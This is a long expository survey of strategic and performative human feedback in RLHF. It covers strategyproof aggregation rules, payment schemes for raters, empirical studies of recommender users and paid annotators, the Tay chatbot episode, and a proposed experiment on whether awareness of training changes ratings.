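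*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a general test for strategyproofness. A strategyproof rule gives each rater a menu of outcomes that depends only on the other raters' reports, then picks the outcome she likes best from it. Under the mean, four reports of 6 let the fifth rater produce anything from 4.8 to 6.8. She likes 6.8 best, but a sincere report gets her 6.4, so the mean fails the test. Under the median, the only outcome on her menu is 6.

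The median is hard to shift by exaggerating because it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose three raters give an answer a 6, and two give it a 1 because it recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. The mean is 4, but the median is 6, as it would be if those two had given the answer a 5. The developer can't tell real alarm from exaggerated alarm by looking at the scores, so a rule that discounts exaggerated alarm also discounts real alarm.

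### Exaggerating through consistency

Most preference data are comparisons, and a rater who can only choose A or B can't exaggerate how strongly she prefers A in a single choice. But in the Bradley–Terry model, choosing A more consistently implies a stronger preference. If a rater who would sincerely choose A 73% of the time chooses it every time, her preference will look much stronger than it is.

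Suppose sincere raters choose A 73% of the time, and a fifth of all raters decide always to choose the same answer:

| What a fifth of raters do | Share choosing A | Fitted reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| Answer sincerely | 73% | ln(0.73 / 0.27) = 1.00 |
| Always choose A | 0.8 × 73% + 20% = 78.4% | ln(0.784 / 0.216) = 1.29 |
| Always choose B | 0.8 × 73% = 58.4% | ln(0.584 / 0.416) = 0.34 |

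Always choosing B has more effect because those raters change 73% of their answers, while the ones who always choose A change only 27%.

Raters who always choose B are exaggerating only if they already lean towards B. Suppose a fifth of raters prefer B as strongly as the rest prefer A. If everyone answered sincerely, this fifth would choose A 27% of the time, the overall share for A would be 63.8%, and the fitted difference would be 0.57. If the fifth always chose B instead, the difference would fall to 0.34. B's supporters would need to make up half of the raters to tie with A's if both sides answered sincerely, but just under a third if B's supporters always chose B.

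Exaggeration can also matter when A is already ahead. Training penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point, so the model doesn't always give the highest-scoring answer. If it started out giving A and B equally often, and the penalty has a weight of 1, it will give A 73% of the time when A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and 78% of the time when A's reward is 1.29 higher.

Exaggerating on one question can also change which answer wins on other questions. Suppose a cautious answer earns 1 point for caution but loses 1.2 points for being long, so a short answer beats it. If exaggeration raises the weight on caution from 1 to 1.29, the cautious answer wins.

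### What the theory of voting allows

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If voters may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, either one voter always decides the result or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking. With only two options, a simple majority vote avoids both problems.

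Each comparison in RLHF has two options, but the developer combines many comparisons to choose among many possible answers. Suppose five raters compare every pair of answers A, B and C. From best to worst, three raters rank them A, B, C and the other two rank them B, A, C. A wins eight comparisons (three against B and five against C), B wins seven and C wins none. When every pair comes up equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives the highest reward to the answer with the most wins, which is A.

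Now the two raters who like B best falsely claim that they prefer C, an answer nobody wants, to A. They still truthfully rank B above A, but the lie about C lowers A's total to 6, and B comes first with 7.

Ranking answers by their total wins is called the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of systems that learn rules for collective decisions, recommends replacing Borda-like averaging with rules that are harder to manipulate. One kind chooses the answer that beats each of the others head to head, if there is one. In this example, that answer is still A after the lie, because A beats both B and C by three votes to two. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that raters can still manipulate such rules in other cases.

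Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied voters with single-peaked preferences, meaning that each voter has one ideal point on a line and likes outcomes less the further they lie from it on either side. When preferences are restricted in this way and voters report only their ideal points, choosing the median is strategyproof, so no voter can gain by exaggerating.

The designer can also add fixed votes, called phantom votes, before taking the median. Adding four phantom votes of 10 to the five scores from the first example makes the median 8, the highest score from a real rater. Nobody can gain by lying under this rule, and it would suit a risk rating in which the most worried rater should decide. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) connects these phantom rules to other descriptions of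 strategyproof voting.

Ratings of a single quality, such as length or formality, may well be single-peaked, but a whole chatbot has many qualities. The work by Jennings and colleagues extends to several dimensions if preferences are separable, meaning that what someone wants on one dimension doesn't depend on the others. A rater who accepts long answers only when the topic is dangerous doesn't have separable preferences if length and danger are separate dimensions.

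Language models also use chance when they answer, so the original theorem doesn't cover them. Gibbard later showed that if voters can have any preferences over the options, a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a mixture of two kinds of rule. One kind lets a single voter decide, and the other only chooses between two fixed options. For example, drawing a voter at random and following that person's choice is strategyproof.

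Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary pooled RLHF is similar to this random draw. They assume that each rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, and that people ask the trained model the same mix of questions as in training. Under these assumptions, each person is on average as well off as if the model had picked a random rater for every question and copied one of that rater's choices.

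If raters always choose the answer they prefer, however slightly, this process is strategyproof, because a rater who lies only makes the model go against her preference when the draw picks her. But if sincere raters are inconsistent, one who would choose A 73% of the time can gain by always choosing it. Once everybody does this, nobody can exaggerate any further, but the data no longer contain information about how strongly people feel.

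The result also depends on the model giving each answer in proportion to its votes. If the developer makes the model always give the highest-scoring answer, the trick with answer C works again.

The welfare lost by ignoring how strongly people feel has no upper limit in theory. In the worst case Wojtowicz and colleagues describe, a few people care a great deal about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way. They estimated preferences from people's real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In each of the four datasets, the random draw lost only a limited part of the best achievable welfare, because the worst-case pattern didn't occur. These estimates assume the recorded choices were sincere, so they measure how much welfare a strategyproof rule would lose, not how much people misreport.

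### Strategyproof RLHF

Kleine Buening and colleagues model the rater's incentives in RLHF. In their model, each of k raters compares n pairs of answers. Every answer has d features, and its value to a rater is the sum of those features, weighted by how much she values each one. A sincere rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with her true weights. A strategic rater picks different weights and answers as if they were hers. The developer wants the policy, meaning the trained model's way of answering, that gives the raters the most total value.

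They first examined two methods that fit a separate reward to each rater instead of pooling everyone's data. One of these, called Pessimistic Social Welfare, maximises the total value while allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. Suppose one rater cares only about brevity and another only about caution, and the developer can choose between two policies:

| | Brevity | Caution | Value to first rater | Value to second rater | Total |
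|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Policy B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both raters are sincere, the method picks A. But suppose the first rater pretends to dislike caution as much as she likes brevity. A then seems to be worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to her, so its total falls to 0.5 and B wins. She gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the second rater gets nothing. She could also make B win just by exaggerating how much she likes brevity. If she claims a weight of 3 on it, A's total is 2 and B's is 2.25.

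The other method, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the value to whichever rater is worst off, which gives raters a reason to seem badly off. Suppose the second rater now gives brevity and caution a weight of 0.5 each. Policy A is worth 0.5 to both raters, while B is worth 0.75 to the first and 0.375 to the second, so the method should choose A. If the first rater again pretends to dislike caution, A seems to be worth nothing to her and the method chooses B, which she prefers.

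Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. Suppose ten raters each value policy A at about 1, and an eleventh gets nothing from it. Policy B is worth nothing to the ten and 0.01 to the eleventh, but it has a lot of some feature that nobody cares about. The eleventh rater claims to value that feature enough to make B seem worth slightly more than 10. The method picks B, and the total value falls from about 10 to 0.01. The same thing happens if the eleventh rater's true gain is even smaller, so the total can fall almost to zero.

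This example works only if the method accepts one report as strong as ten others combined. A rater can submit such a report by always choosing the same option, because the Bradley–Terry formula puts no limit on the strength of a perfectly consistent preference. But in ordinary pooled training, one rater can change only their own share of the data. If one rater in 100 always chose B in the earlier comparison, the fitted difference would fall from 1 to about 0.96. A single rater could still have a large effect on an unusual topic that few others had rated.

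Making RLHF strategyproof can also produce a worse policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the value of the best policy. Their proof turns an election into an RLHF problem by treating each candidate as a possible answer. Voters value their first choice at 1, their second at almost 1 and the rest at almost nothing.

By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a method doesn't use chance, has at least three possible outcomes, and never lets a rater gain by misreporting their preferences, it must always choose the same rater's favorite. Suppose there are ten raters, and the one who decides prefers an answer that the other nine rank last. The method picks that answer, though its total value to the raters is about 1. The decider's second choice, which the other nine rank first, has a total value of about 10.

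Choosing the rater at random doesn't remove the problem. Suppose each of the ten raters has a different favourite answer, and all of them like the same compromise almost as much. Following any one rater produces that rater's favourite, which is worth about 1 in total, while the compromise would have been worth almost 10.

### The pessimistic median

Developers can do better if the trained model's features can vary independently. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm for that case, called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's recorded choices most probable. The algorithm has four steps:

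1. Estimate each rater's weights separately from that rater's comparisons.
2. Work out a range of weights around each estimate that could plausibly have produced the data. More comparisons make the range narrower.
3. For each possible policy, take the median weight on every feature across the raters, using the plausible weights that make the policy look worst.
4. Choose the policy that looks best under this test.

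To see why using the median discourages exaggeration, suppose the developer can adjust each feature, such as caution or brevity, without affecting the others. The best policy then depends only on whether the median weight on each feature is positive or negative. In effect, raters vote on whether to have more or less of each feature. A rater who wants more caution gets one vote for it, even if they claim to want it ten times as much as they do.

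If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, this method would be fully strategyproof. With limited data, an estimation error can put a rater on the wrong side of a vote, and a lie might happen to correct it. The most a rater can gain by lying is proportional to:

κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here δ is the small probability that the guarantee fails. κ is smaller when the pairs shown to the rater cover more of the ways the trained model could behave. Raters can't influence this coverage condition, because it depends on which pairs they see, not on how they answer. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves the limit.

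The algorithm's guarantee also requires the features to be independent, as they are in the caution and brevity example. Real features often constrain one another. For example, a chatbot can't explain every exception to a rule in ten words. The worst case with ten favourite answers doesn't contradict the guarantee because it breaks this condition too, since giving one answer more often means giving the others less often.

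The median policy also approaches the best one as raters and data increase, provided the middle rater and the average rater want the same thing. Suppose nine in ten raters give caution a weight of −0.1 and the tenth gives it a weight of 2. The average is positive but the median is negative, so the algorithm will choose less caution no matter how many raters it has in these proportions. A separate part of the possible loss grows with the number of raters if each supplies the same amount of data. The method therefore suits a team of contractors who each make many comparisons better than millions of users who each give feedback once.

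### Weighting raters by their record

*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) adjusts over time how much each rater's feedback counts. In every round, raters report the probability that one answer is better than another. The developer combines their reports in a weighted average, trains the model and later learns which answers customers preferred. Each rater's weight then shrinks in proportion to the average squared error of their reports.

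Under this rule, exaggerating lowers a rater's expected weight. Suppose a rater correctly believes there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer the first answer. If she reports 70%, her expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If she reports 100%, it is 0.3. Hao and Duan simulated five raters over 100 rounds. Their formula gives a step size of about 0.12 for that case, and with it a rater who always exaggerated this way would end up with about a third of the weight of an equally well-informed sincere rater.

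In this model, neither a plain average nor the median would ever come to favour the most accurate rater. The median is also no longer strategyproof, because raters in the model want to maximise their own influence. They try to guess the middle report so that the developer will use theirs. Whether a rule is strategyproof therefore depends on what raters want.

Hao and Duan assume that raters use their own preferences as forecasts of what customers will like. A rater who wants to teach the model may expect customers to enjoy flattery but still think the model should avoid it. If she said so, her feedback would be given less weight. A rater who cares about the model and not about how much weight her feedback gets might also answer sincerely for 99 rounds to build up influence, then exaggerate in the last one.

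*Users as Annotators* (2025) shows users answers from two models, one known to be better, so it doesn't have to wait for customers' reactions. It gives more weight to users who prefer the better model's answers. This can identify careless users, but a strategic user could pass by choosing sensibly on most questions and distorting their feedback only on the few that matter to them.

### Paying for truthful reports

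Other researchers use money. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine several groups, such as hospitals in the same city, that share one fine-tuned model. Each group reports its size and preferences, and the developer trains the model that maximises total reported value minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

To stop groups from exaggerating, the developer charges each one for the loss its participation causes the others. Economists call this a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment. Suppose one group values a harmless model at 4 and a funny one at 0, while another values the funny model at 6 and the harmless one at 0. The developer chooses the funny model. The second group pays 4, because without it the first group would have got the harmless model, and it still gains 2. If the first group claimed to value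 the harmless model at 7, it would get that model but have to pay 6 for something worth 4 to it.

Sun and colleagues tested this with versions of Llama 2, an open language model, and two simulated groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. Without payments, a group got a model it liked better by overstating its size or by marking down whatever the other group liked. With payments, the extra charge for doing this outweighed the gain. Calculating the exact payments requires one additional training run for each group, so Sun and colleagues suggest approximations that need less computation but weaken some of the guarantees.

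This scheme suits customers who pay for a model. Developers who pay raters can instead base the pay on how each rater's answers fit with other people's. Simply paying raters to agree can backfire, because a rater who expects to be in the minority has a reason to hide her view.

In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) avoid this problem by using a third answer, C. Suppose a rater chooses A over B. If her choice is informative about quality, other raters are more likely to prefer C to B than to prefer C to A. The developer looks up one rater who compared C with B and another who compared C with A. The original rater earns a bonus of 2 if C beat B but lost to A, pays a penalty of 2 if C lost to B but beat A, and gets nothing otherwise. If she had chosen B, the bonus and penalty would be swapped.

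If the true rewards of answers A, C and B are 1, 0.5 and 0, the rater earns 0.49 on average by choosing A and loses 0.49 on average by choosing B. A rater who always chooses the first answer on the screen earns nothing on average if the order is random. The developer may need up to six times as many comparisons to find a suitable third answer for every pair.

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer scheme that has raters rank several answers and pays them according to how many pairs they put in the same order as another randomly chosen rater. If one rater ranks three answers A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two of the three pairs.

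Plain agreement works here under two assumptions. The first is that, before reading the answers, raters have no reason to expect any particular one to rank first. The second is that, after reading them, each rater is more likely to put any two in their true order than in the reverse. A sincere ranking then gives a rater the best chance of reaching any given level of pay, so the scheme also works for people who dislike risk. The first assumption fails if everyone knows that other raters favour long answers regardless of quality.

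In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan propose another payment scheme, which would also reward raters for effort, but they say they still hope to prove its guarantees.

The main approaches rest on quite different assumptions:

| Approach | Assumption about raters | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Median of separate rewards | They care what the model does, and their tastes may differ | Many comparisons from each rater, and features that vary independently |
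| Following a random rater | They care what the model does, and their tastes may differ | Each rater's preferred answer to every question |
| Weighting by past accuracy | They want influence, and their tastes match their forecasts | Later evidence of what customers preferred |
| Charging groups | They care about both the model and money | Groups that will pay, and extra training runs |
| Paying for fit with other raters | They care only about pay, and differ only through error | Several raters judging the same or related answers |

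Paying raters for how well their answers match other raters' works when they disagree only by mistake. But a rater who wants to steer the model often has different values from the rest, and her sincere answer may be the one the others are least likely to give. She then earns more by reporting the majority's view. The developer would get consistent data and might never learn that some people disagree.

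People also don't always care only about pay, as the Ultimatum game experiments suggest, though the sums there were tiny.

### How much a rater needs to know

Ordinary raters are unlikely to use elaborate strategies, because they seldom know enough to make calculations like these. They usually can't see other people's answers, and few know how the developer combines them or how strong the training penalty is. To win by ranking C above A, the two raters in the earlier example needed to know that A and B were close. The work on these mechanisms consists of proofs, simulations and tests on existing data, and none of it includes observations of people misreporting to steer a model.

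Crude exaggeration requires much less knowledge. A rater who expects most people to score an answer too low can just give it the top score. Sun and colleagues prove that in their model without payments, almost any group can gain by understating the value of its least favourite answer, whatever the other groups report. This holds if the group values some answers more than others and gives none a value of zero. A group also needs no knowledge of the others to overstate its size.

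Hao and Duan give two everyday examples. Users may rate something 0 or 10 to pull the average towards their real opinion. Weather forecasters may overstate the chance of rain to gain more influence over a combined forecast, a habit known as "wet bias".

Exaggerating can backfire when there are few raters. Suppose one rater thinks an answer deserves 6 and another thinks it deserves 7. If the second rater reports 10, the mean is 8, which is further from 7 than the 6.5 she would get by reporting sincerely. If there are four other raters and they all report 6, her 10 brings the mean to only 6.8, so she no longer overshoots. In a group of 1,000, raising her score from 8 to 10 moves the mean by only 0.002, so she gains almost nothing by exaggerating, though it also takes no extra effort.

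Exaggeration also does less damage when it comes from both sides. Suppose sincere raters choose A 73% of the time, but 10% of all raters always choose A and another 10% always choose B. The share for A falls to 68.4% and the fitted difference falls to 0.77, the same as if a fifth of the raters had tossed a coin.

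## Strategic feedback outside the laboratory

People try to steer algorithms in everyday life. For example, someone might skip a song she enjoys to avoid a week of similar ones. Most real training data come from users of recommender systems, paid raters, or members of the public who rate chatbot answers. These groups differ in what they know about how their data are used, how much their data affect the system, and what they stand to gain. The evidence of strategic feedback is strongest for recommender users, who mostly train a system for themselves.

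### Users who train their own recommendations

A recommender system picks songs, videos or posts for each user, partly based on that user's past behaviour. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player to test whether people change their behaviour to influence later recommendations. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or gave extreme results.

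Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them. The researchers told half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that their behaviour would help researchers learn what people in general like. Before the second session, they also told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. They told the rest nothing about how it learned. The player chose songs at random throughout, so changes in behaviour could not be reactions to the algorithm adapting.

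People who believed likes and dislikes mattered most used them an average of 11.7 times in the second session, compared with 6.4 times for those who believed listening time mattered most. Those who were told nothing about what mattered most fell in between. Participants who expected personal recommendations also gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. They apparently gave up some listening pleasure to tell the algorithm more about their tastes.

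Cen and colleagues argue that participants weren't just doing what the researchers seemed to want. People who heard that listening time mattered gave fewer likes and dislikes, although their instructions didn't mention either. Expecting recommendations also made people click more on other controls, such as pause, which no instructions mentioned.

Information about how the algorithm learns had about the same effect on participants who would receive recommendations as on the half who would not. This surprised the researchers, because if people adapt to the algorithm to get better recommendations, the information should matter most to those who will receive them. Some participants may have used the like button more simply because the instructions drew attention to it.

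The experiment measures what happens when people expect to benefit personally. It doesn't measure an awareness effect, because everyone knew that an algorithm would learn from their behaviour. Personal benefit clearly mattered here, but in the Ultimatum game, people who would meet their AI rejected low offers about as often as people who would not. The difference may be due to taste in music, since a listener has little reason to teach an algorithm her favourite songs for everyone's sake. The two halves also differed in how much one participant's data could affect the result. Her data would determine her personal recommendations, but would be only a small part of a study of general tastes.

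People can also give more feedback while remaining sincere. A listener who enjoys eight songs and presses the like button for all eight is as sincere as one who presses it for only four. Her feedback becomes strategic when she presses the button for a song she dislikes, or doesn't press it for a song she enjoys, to change what comes next. The counts of likes can't show how often that happened, but some participants described doing it. One gave a thumbs-up to a song they "hated" by the band Blink-182, hoping to hear more punk.

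After the experiment, the researchers asked whether people ever "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. About 47% of the answers described changing behaviour to influence later recommendations, 28% did not, and the rest were unclear. These figures are rough. ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% figure had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across them. Some people kept several accounts for different moods, and others used private browsing so that one search would not change their feed.

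In a newer survey, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (*Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, 2025) questioned 100 users of social media, streaming and music platforms. Of these, 92 believed their actions affected their own recommendations, and 57 believed their actions affected other people's.

| Had ever done this on purpose | To shape their own feed | To shape other people's feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Interacted with an item | 68 | 20 |
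| Avoided interacting with an item | 62 | 20 |

In all, 32 people had done at least one of these things to influence what others saw. Of the 20 who had interacted with items for this reason, 16 wanted to promote creators or sources they liked or supported. Of the 20 who had held back, eight wanted to limit the spread of content they considered harmful. One chose not to "like" a sensational news post, to avoid helping misinformation reach more people. This is teaching feedback if the person would otherwise have "liked" the post.

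Surveys like these probably overstate how often people misreport. The questions ask whether someone has *ever* acted on purpose, and a person can deliberately "like" a video she enjoys. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) has the same problem, because it counts Netflix and TikTok users as strategic if they give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to see more or less of the same kind of content. Platforms offer those buttons partly for that purpose, so someone who uses them that way may be sincere.

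A user can do much to change her own feed, but she has to act with others to have much effect on anyone else's. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes earlier research on TikTok users who followed accounts and shared posts partly to resist the suppression of marginalised groups. Fedorova and colleagues simulated such a campaign with data from Goodreads, a website for readers. They altered the records of many fans of popular books to make it look as if these fans had also read certain little-known books. A recommender trained on the altered data served readers with niche tastes better and lost very little accuracy overall. Because the researchers made the changes themselves, the simulation shows that such a campaign could work, but not how many readers would join one.

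### Paid raters and the expected answer

People paid to rate chatbot answers generally know that their ratings will be used to train AI. The companies that hired raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human preferences between AI answers, obtained consent from all of them to use their data in training models. But paid raters usually gain little from the resulting model. They work for pay and the chance of more work, and both can depend on whether their answers match the ones their employer expects.

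Her instructions are one source of that expectation. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles a rater might have. She might apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider, provide independent evidence, for example about whether an answer is harmful, or help decide how the system should behave, as a representative of the public. A rater who guesses what the developer wants is doing her job in the first role but distorting the data in the other two.

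Many instructions leave the rater's role unclear. The InstructGPT contractors had to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could read this as a request for company policy, her own view or her community's standards.

Developers also compare raters' answers with their own. When OpenAI chose contractors for InstructGPT, it used 75% agreement with its researchers as a soft cut-off, and it answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. For a dataset it built in 2022, Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, though it removed a few who did very poor work. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that raters and researchers agreed 63% of the time in that dataset. The two percentages come from different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't show that OpenAI's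 screening made anyone conform.

A rater might conform to keep her job. Suppose she must match the developer's answer on at least 15 of 20 test questions. If her sincere answers match 70% of the time, she has a 42% chance of passing. If she can match 85% of the time by guessing what the developer wants, her chance rises to 93%. Developers usually mix test questions with ordinary ones so that raters can't recognise them, so she has to guess the expected answer on every question, including those nobody will check.

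Agreement checks can also change a dataset without changing anyone's answers. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A, the other 40 prefer B, and the developer expects A. If half of B's supporters switch to A to keep their jobs, 80% of the answers favour A. If those 20 raters instead answer sincerely and the developer removes them, 60 of the remaining 80 raters, or 75%, favour A. The Bradley–Terry difference is 0.41 with all 100 sincere answers, 1.39 after the switching and 1.10 after the removals. Only the switching is performative feedback, but a developer who looked just at the final dataset would see high agreement in both cases.

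The choice of test questions can reduce this pressure. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study bonuses for raters who do well on hidden tests. They recommend tests that look like ordinary questions but have highly certain answers. An attentive rater can pass these and still give her own opinion on disputed questions, provided she trusts that those aren't tests. But their model of preference ratings assumes that raters differ only in how committed they are, and that less committed raters answer more randomly. A rater who carefully works out the expected answer every time would therefore appear fully committed. The same problem affects the scheme in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), which pays more once a rater's average agreement passes a threshold.

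Paying raters per task creates a different incentive. At 50 cents per comparison, a rater who takes one minute earns $30 an hour, while one who takes three minutes earns $10. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns that flat rates reward speed over accuracy, and that tight deadlines can raise agreement for the wrong reasons. For example, if all the raters save time by choosing the longer answer, they will agree, and the reward model will learn to favour length. This isn't strategic feedback, because the raters aren't trying to influence the model.

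### Do these incentives change the labels?

Most of the evidence that workers adapt their answers to what they think is expected is qualitative. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling published between 2020 and 2025. It uses the term "performative alignment" for workers suppressing their own views and guessing "what the requester wants" because they fear losing their pay. It associates this behaviour especially with workers in poorer countries, but doesn't estimate how many labels change as a result.

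Studies of data labelling document pressure on workers to satisfy clients. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, collected instructions that threatened workers with bans or non-payment. Managers at one Argentine company encouraged staff to think about "what the client might want". *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) cites a finding that 94% of crowdworkers have had work rejected or gone unpaid. It adds that workers who find a task ambiguous are more likely to judge it from the requester's standpoint than to resolve the ambiguity. These studies cover many kinds of labelling, including tasks that often have a correct answer, such as marking objects in scans for computer vision. The pressure could affect chatbot ratings more, because people often have no settled opinion about which answer is better.

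Wu found signs that such opinions can be weak. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. In four of each person's 20 comparisons, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants didn't report 91% of these swaps, and many justified the answer they had rejected. Someone with a firm plan to influence a model would presumably have noticed more often. Some participants may have noticed swaps and gone along with them, since nine who reported none could describe the trick afterwards. The study didn't vary what people knew about training, so it can't show whether that knowledge changes their feedback.

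Researchers who have measured how incentives affect labels have found small changes. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked an AI's suggested labels and corrected its mistakes. They had a weak tendency to underreport errors, which saved them work. A bonus for the best performers made no meaningful difference. The task had correct answers, so an employer's opinion could influence the result less than it could when annotators compare two chatbot answers.

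Together, these studies make it plausible that paid raters shift towards the expected answer. The raters they describe want to keep getting work rather than to change an AI, so they would give the same answers if the developer checked the data and then discarded it. Some may also want to teach the model, but their pay gives them no reason to, and on a large project each rater supplies only a small share of the data.

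### Public votes and thumbs-up ratings

Chatbot users can also supply preference data. ChatGPT sometimes asks users to choose between two answers, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presumes that these choices help to train a reward model. Users may not realise this. Those who do can expect one choice among a very large number to have almost no effect on the model, and they gain little from it unless the chatbot also adapts to them personally. A user with a political cause or a grudge against the company might still try to influence the model. No published study appears to have measured how many do.

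Public rankings give some voters more to gain. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, knowing that their votes affect the ranking. A single vote has very little effect, but a high position is good publicity, so a company or its supporters could benefit from organised voting. The votes directly determine a ranking rather than what a model learns, although a developer may also train on such data.

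*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) used simulations to show that dishonest voters could change the ranking on Chatbot Arena. The researchers cast no false votes on the real site. They told its operators about the problem in August 2024 and helped them develop defences. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists safeguards that the site uses, including vote limits and the detection of malicious users. Both papers show that the operators have reason to worry about self-interested voting, but neither measures how often it happens.

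### Tay

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 for people aged 18 to 24. Users had good reason to think Tay would learn from them, because its website included the line "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). Tay was soon posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust. Microsoft switched it off within 24 hours and said it was "deeply sorry" (BBC, *Tay*). Peter Lee, the company's head of research, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

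These users could see the effect of their actions almost at once, which raters of modern chatbots rarely can. They gained amusement and attention but no money. Most of them were probably poisoning the data rather than teaching.

It isn't clear how much Tay learned from them, and Lee didn't explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a common belief that Tay repeated phrases at users' request and also added them to its vocabulary. If most of the offensive posts were repetition, users could have produced them with a chatbot that learned nothing, and many would probably have enjoyed it just as much. There was also no comparison group of users who thought Tay couldn't learn. The episode is therefore consistent with an awareness effect but doesn't demonstrate one. It does show that a fairly small group can do serious damage when a system responds quickly to what strangers tell it.

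### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared people who know their ratings of language-model answers will train an AI with people who believe they won't. This is the main gap in the evidence. The Ultimatum game experiments made that comparison, but with bargaining choices instead of ratings. Cen and colleagues told all their participants about the training, and the companies that hired the raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* told all the raters.

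Existing quality checks are unlikely to detect strategic feedback. Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four categories: those that reflect no real opinion, those that reflect an opinion formed on the spot, those that result from a faulty question or interface, and those that express a genuine preference. They suggest telling these apart mainly by checking whether answers are consistent, for example by asking the same question again in different words. A rater who always marks down flattery because she thinks chatbots shouldn't flatter would pass such tests even if she enjoys being flattered, and her ratings would count as a genuine preference for blunt answers. The list has no category for strategic feedback, though the researchers say it isn't exhaustive.

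A direct test would be fairly simple. Raters would first consent to any use of their data. The experimenter would then randomly assign each person to be told that their next ratings will or will not train a chatbot, and would use the ratings as stated. Both groups would see the same pairs of answers and the same question, such as "Which answer would you rather receive?" The most useful pairs would contrast an answer people enjoy with one they may think a chatbot should give, such as a flattering answer and a frank one.

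To tell strategic feedback from performative feedback, the experimenter should separately vary whether raters expect someone to check their answers. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) used a similar method with people who categorised images with an AI's help. Some learned that the specialists evaluating their work would see how much they had relied on the AI.

If the effect is small, such a test would need many more people than the bargaining games did. If each person rated one pair and opinion was evenly divided, the experimenter would need about 1,570 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of five percentage points. Having each person rate many pairs would reduce that number, though not in proportion, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

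## What a model learns from altered feedback, and when that is a bias

Suppose an AI will play the proposer in the Ultimatum game, offering people a share of $10 and trying to keep as much as it can. It learns from records of how often people accept offers of $1 to $5. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Offer | AI's share | Acceptance in ordinary play | AI's average income | Acceptance by people who know they are training it | Average income the AI would expect |
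|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $9 | 50% | $4.50 | 25% | $2.25 |
| $2 | $8 | 60% | $4.80 | 35% | $2.80 |
| $3 | $7 | 75% | **$5.25** | 50% | $3.50 |
| $4 | $6 | 85% | $5.10 | 85% | **$5.10** |
| $5 | $5 | 98% | $4.90 | 98% | $4.90 |

In ordinary play, the AI's best offer is $3, which earns it an average of $5.25 (0.75 × $7). People who know they are training the AI reject more low offers. With their data, a $3 offer seems to earn only $3.50 on average, so the AI offers $4.

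The AI now underestimates how many people accept low offers in ordinary play. It predicts that 50 in 100 people will accept $3 when 75 would, and its predictions for $1 and $2 are also 25 percentage points too low. But the mistake costs it only 15 cents a game on average, because it earns $5.10 by offering $4 instead of $5.25 by offering $3. The people it plays with gain much more, as their average income rises from 0.75 × $3, or $2.25, to 0.85 × $4, or $3.40.

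The AI switches to $4 once fewer than about 73% of people accept $3. This happens if only 9% of people answer as in the training column and the rest answer as usual. Such a small share is enough because the payoffs in this example are close together.

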